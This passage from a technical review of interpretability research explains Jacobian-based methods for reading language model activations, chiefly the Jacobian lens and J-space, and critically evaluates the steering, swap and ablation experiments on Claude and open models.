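(The unchanged value for OLMo is 55.5 here and about 42 in the paper's main calculation.)

Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in each model. Random numbers of the same size didn't produce the collapse in effective rank, so the collapse depends on the non-normal structure that training created. The eigenvalues matter too, since Llama's effective rank was still only 45 without the non-normal part.

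The researchers also kept the non-normal part but expressed it in random coordinates at each layer, which gave an effective rank of 16.5 in Llama and 305 in OLMo. The collapse in OLMo must therefore depend heavily on how the coordinates of different layers fit together, which is consistent with the greater alignment between its neighbouring layers.

The paper also reports a check that removes the non-normal part of R and then adds the identity back. The results were similar, which the paper presents as evidence that the identity doesn't cause the collapse. But adding the identity to a matrix raises each eigenvalue by 1 and leaves the non-normal part unchanged, so this procedure is mathematically equivalent to the original one and the check couldn't have failed.

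These experiments changed the matrices, not the running model, so they show what produces the low effective rank of the product but not whether the model needs non-normality to predict text.

### Graph communities and amplification

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* also examines whether the correlations between a unit (one of the numbers in an activation) and the other units predict how the Jacobian acts on it. At each layer, the researchers measured how strongly every pair of units correlated across the 1,000 passages, connected each unit to the 20 others it correlated with most strongly (positively or negatively), and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities. A unit's participation coefficient measures how evenly its connections are spread across these communities. It is 0 if all the connections go to one community and 0.75 if they are divided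 equally among four.

The researchers measured a unit's amplification as the length of its column in the Jacobian, which is the size of the response to a small change in that unit. They then compared the 10% of units with the highest participation, called boundary units, to the 10% with the lowest.

In trained OLMo, the Jacobian amplified boundary units significantly more in 24 of 32 layers. Llama had the same pattern in 16 of 32. In Gemma, the effect was positive in four layers and negative in 13. The paper links the sign of the effect to self-alignment, with suppression in layers where self-alignment was below about 0.1 and amplification where it was above about 0.5.

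The effects are modest, with a median difference in trained OLMo of about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also depend on the clustering algorithm. Amplification was significant in only 12.5–37.5% of trained OLMo's layers with three alternative algorithms, compared with 75% with the chosen method. Because the units are coordinates, rotating the residual stream would also change the communities, even though rotation preserves the distances and angles between activations.

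The untrained OLMo model helps separate what training adds from what the architecture already provides.

| OLMo 3 7B | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-alignment in early, middle and late layers | 0.64, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.43, 0.65, 0.86 |
| Overlap between neighbouring layers (chance is 0.016) | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Effective rank of the full product | 326 | 42 |
| Layers that significantly amplify boundary units | 0 of 32 | 24 of 32 |

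Training produced most of the non-normality, the collapse and the amplification of boundary units. The communities come partly from the architecture, since even in all 32 layers of the untrained model they accounted for more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes did.

### One matrix for one relation

A researcher can also compute a single Jacobian across several layers, from a word's activation in the middle of the model to the model's answer to a question about that word. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced this method in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", they computed the Jacobian from the activation at the end of the name to the final activation, which the model uses to predict "trumpet".

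They averaged over eight examples of a relation to get the approximation

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's activation, o is the final activation, W is the average Jacobian and b is the average of the constants that make the first-order approximation correct at each example. The multiplier β compensates for W's tendency to underestimate changes in the output. Hernandez and colleagues then applied the formula to new subjects and checked whether its top word matched the model's.

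In GPT-J, an early open model, the formula reproduced the model's answers for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. It failed on others that GPT-J answered correctly. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of those answers.

For the sport a person plays, the formula worked from about layer 7 to layer 17, then its accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy didn't fall this way when the prompt left out the words that express the relation, so that the answer came directly after the name. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late activations switch from holding information about the subject to holding information about the next word.

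They also tested the matrices in misleading contexts by giving GPT-J a false statement twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and having it complete a third copy. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time, but the formula recovered it from the subject's activation in 54% of cases. This is good evidence that one averaged matrix can work outside the contexts used to compute it.

Hernandez and colleagues also used an approximate inverse of the matrix W to calculate how to change a subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer. Relations with more accurate formulas tended to be easier to edit, with a correlation of 0.84 when they chose the layers that worked best for editing.

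*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tests whether the average Jacobian works without the constant b. In GPT-J, the Jacobian term Ws alone matched the model's top token 90% of the time on 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular to plural, and the full formula matched it 95% of the time. On relations of meaning and factual knowledge, Ws alone matched it 40% of the time and the full formula 61%.

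Plurals are the most convincing case. The matrix produced irregular forms such as "children" and "women", so it wasn't just adding an "s". But for nouns ending in "-ness", the top prediction was just the stem in 35 of 48 examples. Both studies check only the first token of an answer, so repeating the stem can count as a success if the model splits the word after the stem.

The matrix alone did less well on prefixes such as "un-" and "over-". Xia and Kalita note that most answers for these relations begin with the prefix, so there are very few different first tokens. A constant can supply a token shared by nearly every answer, but not a different plural for each noun. Object colours in Llama-7b also depended heavily on the constant, where Ws alone matched 19% of the model's answers and the full formula matched 70%.

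The formula works much better for some relations than for others. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, argue that this depends largely on what is already available in the subject's activation. In OLMo 3 7B, the formula matched 87.5% of the model's answers for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored.

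A test of the explanation used Jacobians computed with the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filled in with other entities of the same type. The test applied these Jacobians to the difference between the subject's activation and those of the other entities. This produced a ranking of words associated with that subject in particular, without using the relation. Relations whose answers ranked higher tended to have more accurate formulas, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. The pattern also held in six other models.

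The number of possible answers explains some of the exceptions. The formula for the gender of a name was more accurate than the ranking predicted, probably because there were only two possible answers. The formulas for parents and chief executives, relations with hundreds of possible answers, were less accurate than predicted. The formula for a person's university also did unexpectedly well, but the model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a high score there is weak evidence that the matrix can tell one university from another.

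## Averaging Jacobians over many inputs to get the Jacobian lens

Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over eight examples of one relation, so each matrix described how GPT-J answers one kind of question. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand unrelated passages of text, which gave them one matrix for each layer of a Claude model. They used each matrix to turn any activation at its layer into a ranked list of words. Anthropic announced the method in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*, a post for general readers.

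### From a thousand passages to one matrix per layer

The passages were 128 tokens long and came from text resembling the model's pretraining data. For each passage, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model and store the activation at every layer and position.
2. Pick one of the numbers in the final-layer activation, such as the tenth, and add up its values at all 128 positions.
3. Run a backward pass from this sum to get its derivative with respect to every activation at every earlier layer.
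4. At each layer, average these derivatives over the 128 positions. This gives one row (here the tenth) of that layer's matrix.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other number in the final-layer activation to fill in the remaining rows.

The last step is to average the matrices from all the passages. The result for layer ℓ is

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over passages and positions t′ ≥ t

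where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Positions before t don't appear because attention never carries information backwards. Step 2 adds up the effects on later positions where the formula averages them, which makes the computed matrix 64.5 times larger for a 128-token passage. This doesn't matter, because the readout rescales the result anyway.

A 128-token passage contains 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t, and only 128 of them pair a position with itself, so most of the derivatives describe effects on later tokens. *A review of Anthropic's Global Workspace paper* explains why this helps with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models typically retrieve facts about Jordan as soon as they process his name, before they reach "plays the sport of". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", but it is plausible a little later.

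Averaging over passages is meant to separate a model's general tendency to say a word from its use of that word in one context. Suppose a small step along some direction raises the score of "basketball" by 3 in every passage. In only one passage out of a hundred, which asks about the player's city, the same step also raises "Chicago" by 4. A Jacobian from that passage alone would rank "Chicago" first, but the average effects over all hundred passages are 3 for "basketball" and 0.04 for "Chicago".

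For a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation, the procedure takes 4,096 backward passes per passage, or about 4.1 million across all passages. Each pass covers all the layers at once, and researchers can run many passes in parallel. Once the matrices are computed, reading an activation takes only one extra matrix multiplication. *Jacobian Lens*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has matrices for some open models, so others can use the method without repeating the calculation.

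### J-lens vectors

To read an activation h, Gurnee and colleagues compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Here J · h replaces the final-layer activation, norm is the model's final rescaling, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

Multiplying W_U by J gives a matrix whose rows are the J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. Up to the final rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with h.

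For example, suppose a model's activations have two numbers and its unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Suppose also that, on average, the later layers add the second number to the first, so J has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The J-lens vector is then (1, 1) for "cat" and still (0, 1) for "dog". An activation of (1, 2) scores 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", so "cat" ranks first. Applying the unembedding vectors directly to the activation would give 1 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", so "dog" would rank first.

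A token's J-lens vector is also the direction in which a small step of fixed length raises the token's score the most, on average over contexts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* derives this from the linearity of averaging, after folding the fixed part of the final rescaling into the unembedding matrix. In each context, a small step changes the score by the inner product of the step with that context's gradient. The average change is therefore the inner product of the step with the average gradient, which is the J-lens vector, and it is largest when the step points in the same direction as that vector.

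Ostrow and colleagues show that each J-lens vector is a weighted sum of the averaged matrix's input singular directions, rather than a single singular vector. The weight on each direction is its singular value times the inner product of the matching output direction with the token's unembedding vector. If two singular values are 10 and 1, a token that matches both output directions equally well gets a J-lens vector that lies almost entirely along the first input direction. Two tokens with very different unembedding vectors can therefore have similar J-lens vectors.

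### The J-space is a union of cones

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, far more than the number of entries in an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 128,000 tokens and activations of 4,096 numbers. This makes the J-lens vectors overcomplete, and they can span the entire residual stream. If they do, every activation can be written as a combination of them in infinitely many ways, so lying in their span doesn't distinguish one activation from another.

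Gurnee and colleagues observed that only a few J-lens vectors were strongly active at once. They therefore defined the J-space as the set of nonnegative combinations of at most k J-lens vectors, where k is usually no more than 25. Each set of k vectors generates a cone of such combinations, and the J-space is the union of all these cones.

Suppose the J-lens vectors in a plane are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). If k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. It isn't a subspace, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1), or the negative of the first, (−1, 0). If k = 2, the J-space is the whole plane, because every point lies on one of the rays or between two neighbouring ones.

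The choice of k therefore largely determines how small the J-space is. To choose k, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed activations from increasing numbers of J-lens vectors and did the same with random directions. They set k at the point where adding another J-lens vector improved the reconstruction less than adding another random direction did. In the middle layers, the median was around 25 vectors, though the number varied with the context. With that many vectors, the J-lens vectors explained more of the activations' variance than the random directions did, but never by more than 10 percentage points.

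An activation is rarely exactly in the J-space. Its J-space component is the nearest point in that space. An exhaustive search for this point would have to check more than 10¹⁰² sets of 25 vectors from a vocabulary of 128,000, so the researchers use a greedy method called gradient pursuit. It picks the J-lens vector that best matches the activation, adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error, and repeats with the remainder. The result may not be the nearest point.

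The decomposition can give different words from the ranked list. If "fruit" and "fruits" have nearly the same J-lens vector, both will rank highly in the list, but the decomposition needs only one. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies both methods to directions instead of activations, to find the words that a direction makes a model more likely to say. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) keeps the limit of 25 vectors.

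Gurnee and colleagues also propose a way to compare two J-spaces, such as ones from different versions of the Jacobian. They measure each activation's distance to both J-spaces, then take the root-mean-square difference between the two distances over many activations. But a value near zero would not show that the J-spaces contain the same directions. Suppose one J-space is the ray along (1, 0), the other is the ray along (0, 1), and all the activations are positive multiples of (1, 1). Every activation is then equally far from both rays, so the measure is zero even though the rays are perpendicular. This matters in practice because J-spaces leave most of the variance unexplained. The measure would also be zero for two unrelated J-spaces that each explained 7% of every activation.

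The formula for these distances also does not suit a comparison of J-spaces as unions of cones. It projects activations onto the full span of each set of k vectors, which allows negative coefficients, whereas the comparison would need distances to the cones, which allow only nonnegative ones. For example, the point (−1, 0) is at distance 0 from the span of (1, 0) but at distance 1 from the ray from the origin through (1, 0).

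### Comparison with the logit lens and tuned lens

The forum post *interpreting GPT* introduced the logit lens for GPT-2. In the notation of the Jacobian lens, this older method sets J to the identity matrix, which assumes that each direction means the same thing at every layer.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) replaced the identity at each layer with a fitted matrix and constant vector. According to the documentation, *Tuned Lens*, this is necessary because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers. Training adjusts the matrix and vector so that the resulting predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens more predictive and reliable than the logit lens.

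Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, logit lens and tuned lens on prompts where the model must infer a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. One prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before answering "red". The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but produced only fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers and ranked "Mars" lower.

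They then scored each lens on how highly it ranked the hidden word at any layer, using six types of prompt. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and word associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. The tuned lens did worst and found almost none of the hidden words in the association and poetry prompts, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

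The order reversed when Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicted the model's actual next token. The tuned lens was the best and the J-lens the worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. They consider this an advantage, since a lens that predicts the final answer early can hide the steps that lead to it. That is reasonable if the aim is to find those steps, but the result also means the J-lens is a poor approximation of what the later layers do to a particular activation.

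A fitted map and a Jacobian differ most when an activation is correlated with the model's output without causing it. Suppose a model takes its answer entirely from an earlier token, and the activation we are reading contains a copy of the answer that no later layer uses. A fitted map would use the copy to predict the answer, even though the derivative of the answer with respect to the copy would be zero.

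The review's explanation is instead that the change is infinitesimal, which leaves no room for further processing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hernandez and colleagues also used derivatives, and their matrices turned "Miles Davis" into "trumpet". All their prompts for that relation asked about instruments, whereas few passages in a general sample would. So the variety of the passages probably matters as much as the use of derivatives.

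The J-lens doesn't always outperform the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an informal forum post, reports that the J-lens ranked correct answers lower than the logit lens in all 11 layers, and that its ranking of the correct answer reached single digits only at the last of these layers. The small sample (30 sequences, then 150) probably isn't the reason, since 10 prompts were enough for the J-lens to outperform the logit lens in Sonnet 4.5. Some of these results agree with what Gurnee and colleagues found about predicting outputs. But the post also reports that the J-lens did worse on the task where the theory behind it predicts it should do better, which may mean that the method works less well in a model as small as GPT-2.

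### Variants of the lens

Gurnee and colleagues tested several changes to the method. Their default lens for Sonnet 4.5 measures effects on the second-to-last layer, then applies the unembedding matrix directly to the result. They skip the last layer because including it sometimes added irrelevant words to the readout. They suggest that this layer mainly fine-tunes next-token predictions.

Another variant uses only the present token. It measures an activation's effect on the output at its own position and blocks attention between positions. This makes it more like the logit lens, and according to the review, it beat the logit lens only slightly in the quantitative tests. So most of the J-lens's advantage on those tests seems to come from including later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues still found the present-token version qualitatively better than the logit lens in earlier layers. They also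 considered the opposite version, which counts only later tokens.

A third variant freezes attention but not the gates or the normalisation, whereas Golden's detached Jacobian freezes all three. This variant sometimes gave directions with a larger causal effect on the output.

The researchers also tried taking the median of each Jacobian entry instead of the mean, because some passages and positions produced extremely large derivatives. The results were fairly similar across all these choices, though the mean was slightly better at finding hidden words. The mean also guarantees that each J-lens vector is the best average direction for raising a token's score, which the median does not.

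Ostrow and colleagues propose weighting later positions by a wave instead of equally. If a direction's effect is +1 on the next token, −1 on the one after, and so on, its effects cancel in the ordinary lens, but they add up if the weights also alternate between +1 and −1. A family of lenses with different frequencies could separate slowly changing information, such as a document's topic, from information that changes with every word. They demonstrated this on a small artificial task.

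### The constant term that the readout drops

Gurnee and colleagues describe the readout as replacing all the later layers with the matrix J. But a first-order approximation also has a constant term. If F is the computation in the later layers and h₀ is the activation at which we take the derivative, the approximation is

F(h) ≈ F(h₀) + J(h − h₀) = Jh + b, where b = F(h₀) − Jh₀

This approximation is accurate only when h is close to h₀. The Jacobian lens drops b and multiplies J by the whole activation h rather than by a small change from h₀.

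For example, the function y² has slopes of 2, 4 and 6 at the points 1, 2 and 3, so its average slope over those points is 4. The constants in the tangent lines at those points are −1, −4 and −9, which average about −4.67.

| y | True value of y² | Average slope × y | Average slope × y, plus average constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 7.33 |

Without the constant, the estimate is too high at every point, but the constant doesn't affect comparisons between points. Both the estimate and the true value rise by 8 between y = 1 and y = 3. Similarly, a constant in the Jacobian lens would add the same vector to J · h for every activation at a layer, so it couldn't help distinguish one activation from another.

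The constant could, however, change the order of the words for a single activation. Suppose J · h gives scores of 3 for "orange" and 1 for "the", and the constant adds 4 to "the" because it is a common word. The full approximation would put "the" first, while the lens, which leaves out the constant, puts "orange" first. "Orange" is more useful to someone who wants to know what is particular to this activation.

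The tuned lens provides some evidence that dropping the constant helps. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant. Because this constant is the same whatever the model is reading, it can improve predictions of the output without revealing anything about the activation.

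One attempt to justify the readout treats J as the best straight-line fit between activations and outputs. Ostrow and colleagues attribute this argument to Yan and colleagues (2026), who base it on Stein's lemma. The lemma implies that, for a Gaussian input, a function's average slope equals the slope of its least-squares line. For example, if y is Gaussian with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, both slopes are 4 for the function y².

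Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from Gaussian, since a few of their values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The average slope can then differ greatly from the slope of the fitted line. If y is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 the rest of the time, the average slope of y² is 2, but the fitted line has a slope of 10. Even in the Gaussian case, the fitted line is 4y − 3, so the lemma doesn't justify dropping the constant.

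A better justification treats the activation as a small change to other contexts. Suppose we shrink an activation h to 1% of its size and add it to the activations in many other passages. On average, the final activations change by about 0.01 · Jh. Shrinking h doesn't change how the readout ranks words, so the ranking reflects how much a small amount of h would promote each word in other contexts. Jh needs no constant term here because it describes a change in the final activations, not their full value. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' description of the list as words that the activation is disposed to make the model say "on average across contexts".

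This interpretation doesn't imply that the activation has the same effect at full strength or in the passage it came from. It is also only approximate for vocabulary scores, because the effect of the final rescaling depends on the activation already there. If all the activations at a layer share a large component, that component affects every readout, even though it isn't specific to any one activation.

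Subtracting a baseline removes the shared component. To build a vector for a concept, Gurnee and colleagues take the activation for a prompt about it and subtract the average for 100 other concepts. The lens is easier to justify for such differences than for whole activations.

The support for reading out a whole activation is therefore mainly empirical. The strongest evidence from readouts alone is the comparison on hidden words, since the researchers knew in advance which word to look for. A list of words that seems relevant to a prompt is much weaker evidence, because a reader might consider many words relevant.

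### Concepts that take more than one token

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it can identify only concepts that are single tokens. Sonnet 4.5 splits "blackmail" into pieces, and the closest the lens can get is "black". The review gives the example of a model that uses a separate token for each digit. Such a model may well have a direction for twenty-two, but the lens would have no vector for it. Even when every word has its own token, the list of tokens the lens produces doesn't show how the words relate to each other, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from several different thoughts.

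It is hard to extend the method directly, because the later tokens of a word become likely only after the model has produced the first one. Gurnee and colleagues therefore propose a template lens, which doesn't use Jacobians. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and stop just before the word. They then computed

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average activation at the end of the passages for word w, μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

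On 126 questions whose hidden words were one to four tokens long, the J-lens did much worse as the words got longer, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. But like the tuned lens, the template lens is a fitted predictor that sometimes gives the final answer too early. Some words appeared in many readouts where they seemed irrelevant, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues use Stein's lemma to argue that templates approximate J-lens vectors, although they acknowledge that the lemma's assumptions don't hold exactly.

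Another method, the oracle lens, produces whole phrases without a predefined list. One model learns to convert a phrase into a template vector. Another learns by reinforcement learning to propose phrases whose vectors add up to a good approximation of an activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance on new text after a rescaling that equalises the variance in all directions, so the figure isn't comparable with the J-space's share of less than 10%.

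For a message describing an acetaminophen overdose, the oracle produced "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" before the model replied. A phrase like this is easier to interpret than a list of single words. But the phrases come from two additional trained models and templates fitted to text, so they are only indirect evidence about the directions in the averaged Jacobian.

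## Testing whether the directions found have causal effects

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words for any vector, even a random one, so a readable list is weak evidence of structure in the model.

The prompt itself can also put words on the list. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" came top of the list at a range of layers. This looks like a model holding a thought on request. But in a larger set of trials, just naming a concept in the prompt, without any instruction, usually put it at the top of the list, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only modestly to the rate. (Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant did lower the rate.)

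A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's Global Workspace paper* used the lens to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that used only word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

A word may correctly describe information that no later layer uses. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as the word's meaning would predict.

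### Steering, ablation and swaps

Steering adds a multiple αv of a J-lens vector v to an activation h. Ablation removes the part of h along v. A swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in h and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

Suppose h = (3, 0.8, 5), the source word's J-lens vector is v_s = (1, 0, 0), and the target word's is v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Ablating v_s gives (0, 0.8, 5). Because the two vectors overlap, this also lowers the target word's score (its inner product with h) from 2.44 to 0.64. Ablating one word can therefore partly ablate words with similar vectors.

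To perform a swap, we first write h in terms of the two vectors:

h = 2.4·v_s + 1·v_t + (0, 0, 5)

The lens coordinates are 2.4 and 1. If they trade places, h becomes

1·v_s + 2.4·v_t + (0, 0, 5) = (2.44, 1.92, 5)

The third number stays at 5 because it is outside the plane of the two vectors. The words' scores also trade places, and the length of h doesn't change. Both happen whenever the two J-lens vectors are equally long. Keeping the length of h the same is an advantage over steering, which can produce activations of unusual size.

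Some experiments double the change that the swap makes. In this example, the source coordinate then falls to −0.4 and the target coordinate rises to 3.8, which is higher than the original source coordinate.

### Naming a chosen word

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. In one trial the model answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors at every token position, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this with random targets that weren't among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap moved the target into the top five in 88% of trials.

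We should expect much of this success from the definition of a J-lens vector, but the result confirms that the average effect carries over to particular prompts.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports a similar check on 19 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers steered each model towards 300 words, one at a time, about halfway through its layers. In 18 models, the chosen word came first out of 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words. The exception was Qwen3-8B, at 52%, but it reached 98.7% when they steered at a later layer. The overlap between two words' J-lens vectors also predicted how steering towards one would change the other's probability, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. (The researchers also transferred these vectors between models.)

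Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether directions outside the J-space could work as well. They used the concept vectors described earlier, which come from prompts about a concept and not from the lens. They split each one into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%. (A small share of variance is compatible with a large effect on the output, for reasons that belong with what the average keeps and loses.)

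The difference between 59% and 5% is large, but the method favours the J-space part, partly because the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance and so only about a quarter of the vector's length, which means rescaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The percentages therefore compare the two parts at equal length, not at the sizes they have in the model.

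Second, the remainder from the fit is roughly perpendicular to the J-lens vectors the fit used. If these include the vector for the concept's own name, a small step along the remainder barely changes that word's score on average. The low figure for the remainder is therefore also partly a result of how the fit is done.

The result of another experiment follows less directly from how the vectors are defined. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any thought it detected. When they added the "lightning" vector throughout the user's message, the model reported lightning at the appropriate point in its answer and didn't say the word before then. Across 100 concepts, it reported the added concept in most trials. The definition implies that adding the vector will make "lightning" more likely at later positions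 on average, but not that the model will say the word only when reporting a thought.

### Changing an unspoken step

A J-lens vector's definition is even less useful for predicting what happens when the model uses the word without saying it. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The "ant" vector is defined as the direction that promotes "ant", which does not imply that it would promote "6".

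Gurnee and colleagues tried this on 50 questions with one unstated step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the review, considers a simpler explanation. Suppose the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then combine a general French direction with the capital-city direction and get "Paris" without first identifying the country. Swapping France for China would still change the answer to "Beijing".

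If the simpler explanation were right, swapping the two answers should work about as well as swapping the two countries at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the unspoken step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%. Nanda considers this strong evidence against the simpler explanation. But in his team's reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, both kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts, so that explanation may still apply to some questions or models.

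The simpler explanation also does not easily account for how the model writes rhymes. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the line. After "fight" was swapped with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which suggests that the model used the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

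To test whether the J-space is also special in reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues made vectors for the unspoken steps without using the lens. For each step, they averaged the activations from different prompts that implied it, then subtracted the average across all steps. The J-space part, with up to 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. They also repeated the swaps of the remainder while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run.

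| What the swap changed | Naming task: target in top five | Two-step questions: target answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The two-step questions are the better evidence that the J-space matters for reasoning, because the target answer is a different word from the swapped concept. On these questions, swapping the remainder alone also changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the remainder has a causal effect too.

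Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the clamped trials that the remainder works by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. That is plausible, but besides blocking this route, clamping keeps the original concept in place at every layer, where it continues to promote the original answer. If the remainder also had a weaker route that bypassed the J-space, the original concept could outweigh its effect. The clamped figure of 6% therefore doesn't rule out a second route.

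On multi-step questions, ablating the J-lens vector for the hidden word changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the logit lens or tuned lens vector. Swapping J-lens vectors was also more successful than swapping the older lenses' vectors in all three Claude models.

The template lens, which uses averaged activations instead of Jacobians, did about as well as the J-lens on swaps of single-token words. It could also swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven", neither of which is a single token, and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. These results make it less likely that the effects are an artefact of averaging Jacobians. But the template lens is also meant to detect what the model is about to say, so the two methods aren't fully independent.

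### One direction, several tasks

If a direction represents a concept in general, changing it should affect any task that uses the concept. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for France's capital, language and continent. The same swap of the "France" and "China" vectors changed the answers to those for China.

They then tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 ordered pairs of words per question. The model ranked the correct answer for the new word first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). So the directions are reusable, but they don't work reliably enough to count as the model's only representation of these concepts.

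Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original word's J-lens vector had a low cosine similarity with the activation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space or use directions for them that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words.

A word's direction can also affect the model's output in one task and not in another. In an experiment with eight passages, the researchers replaced the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language, such as Spanish with French. When asked which language the passage was in, Sonnet 4.5 then answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

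"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, so a reader with only the word lists could not have told which tasks depended on it.

Line lengths gave a somewhat different result. Sonnet 4.5 wrapped a passage at the right width without any numbers appearing in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

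These experiments support a distinction between information represented somewhere in the model and information the model has put into the J-space for a particular purpose. One experiment used only eight passages and the other only eleven, but the contrast was nearly complete in both.

### Ablating the most active directions

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the J-space more broadly. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors over a range of layers, but spared those for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid simply deleting the answer.

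When the ablation covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. The ablation changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less.

The researchers then tested the model on 14 tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, grammatical acceptability and finding answers in a passage. It fell below that of the unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on translation, summarisation, analogies and several other tasks. Performance on mathematics problems declined less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, which makes sense if written steps can replace steps in the J-space.

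Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. However, most of the unaffected tasks have few possible answers or let the model copy from the text, whereas most of those where performance fell require it to produce its own answer. Moderate damage might leave the model's choice among four options unchanged but still spoil a translation. The sharp drop on trivia questions is a particular problem for the proposed division, because these questions mostly test recall, which the researchers elsewhere count as automatic.

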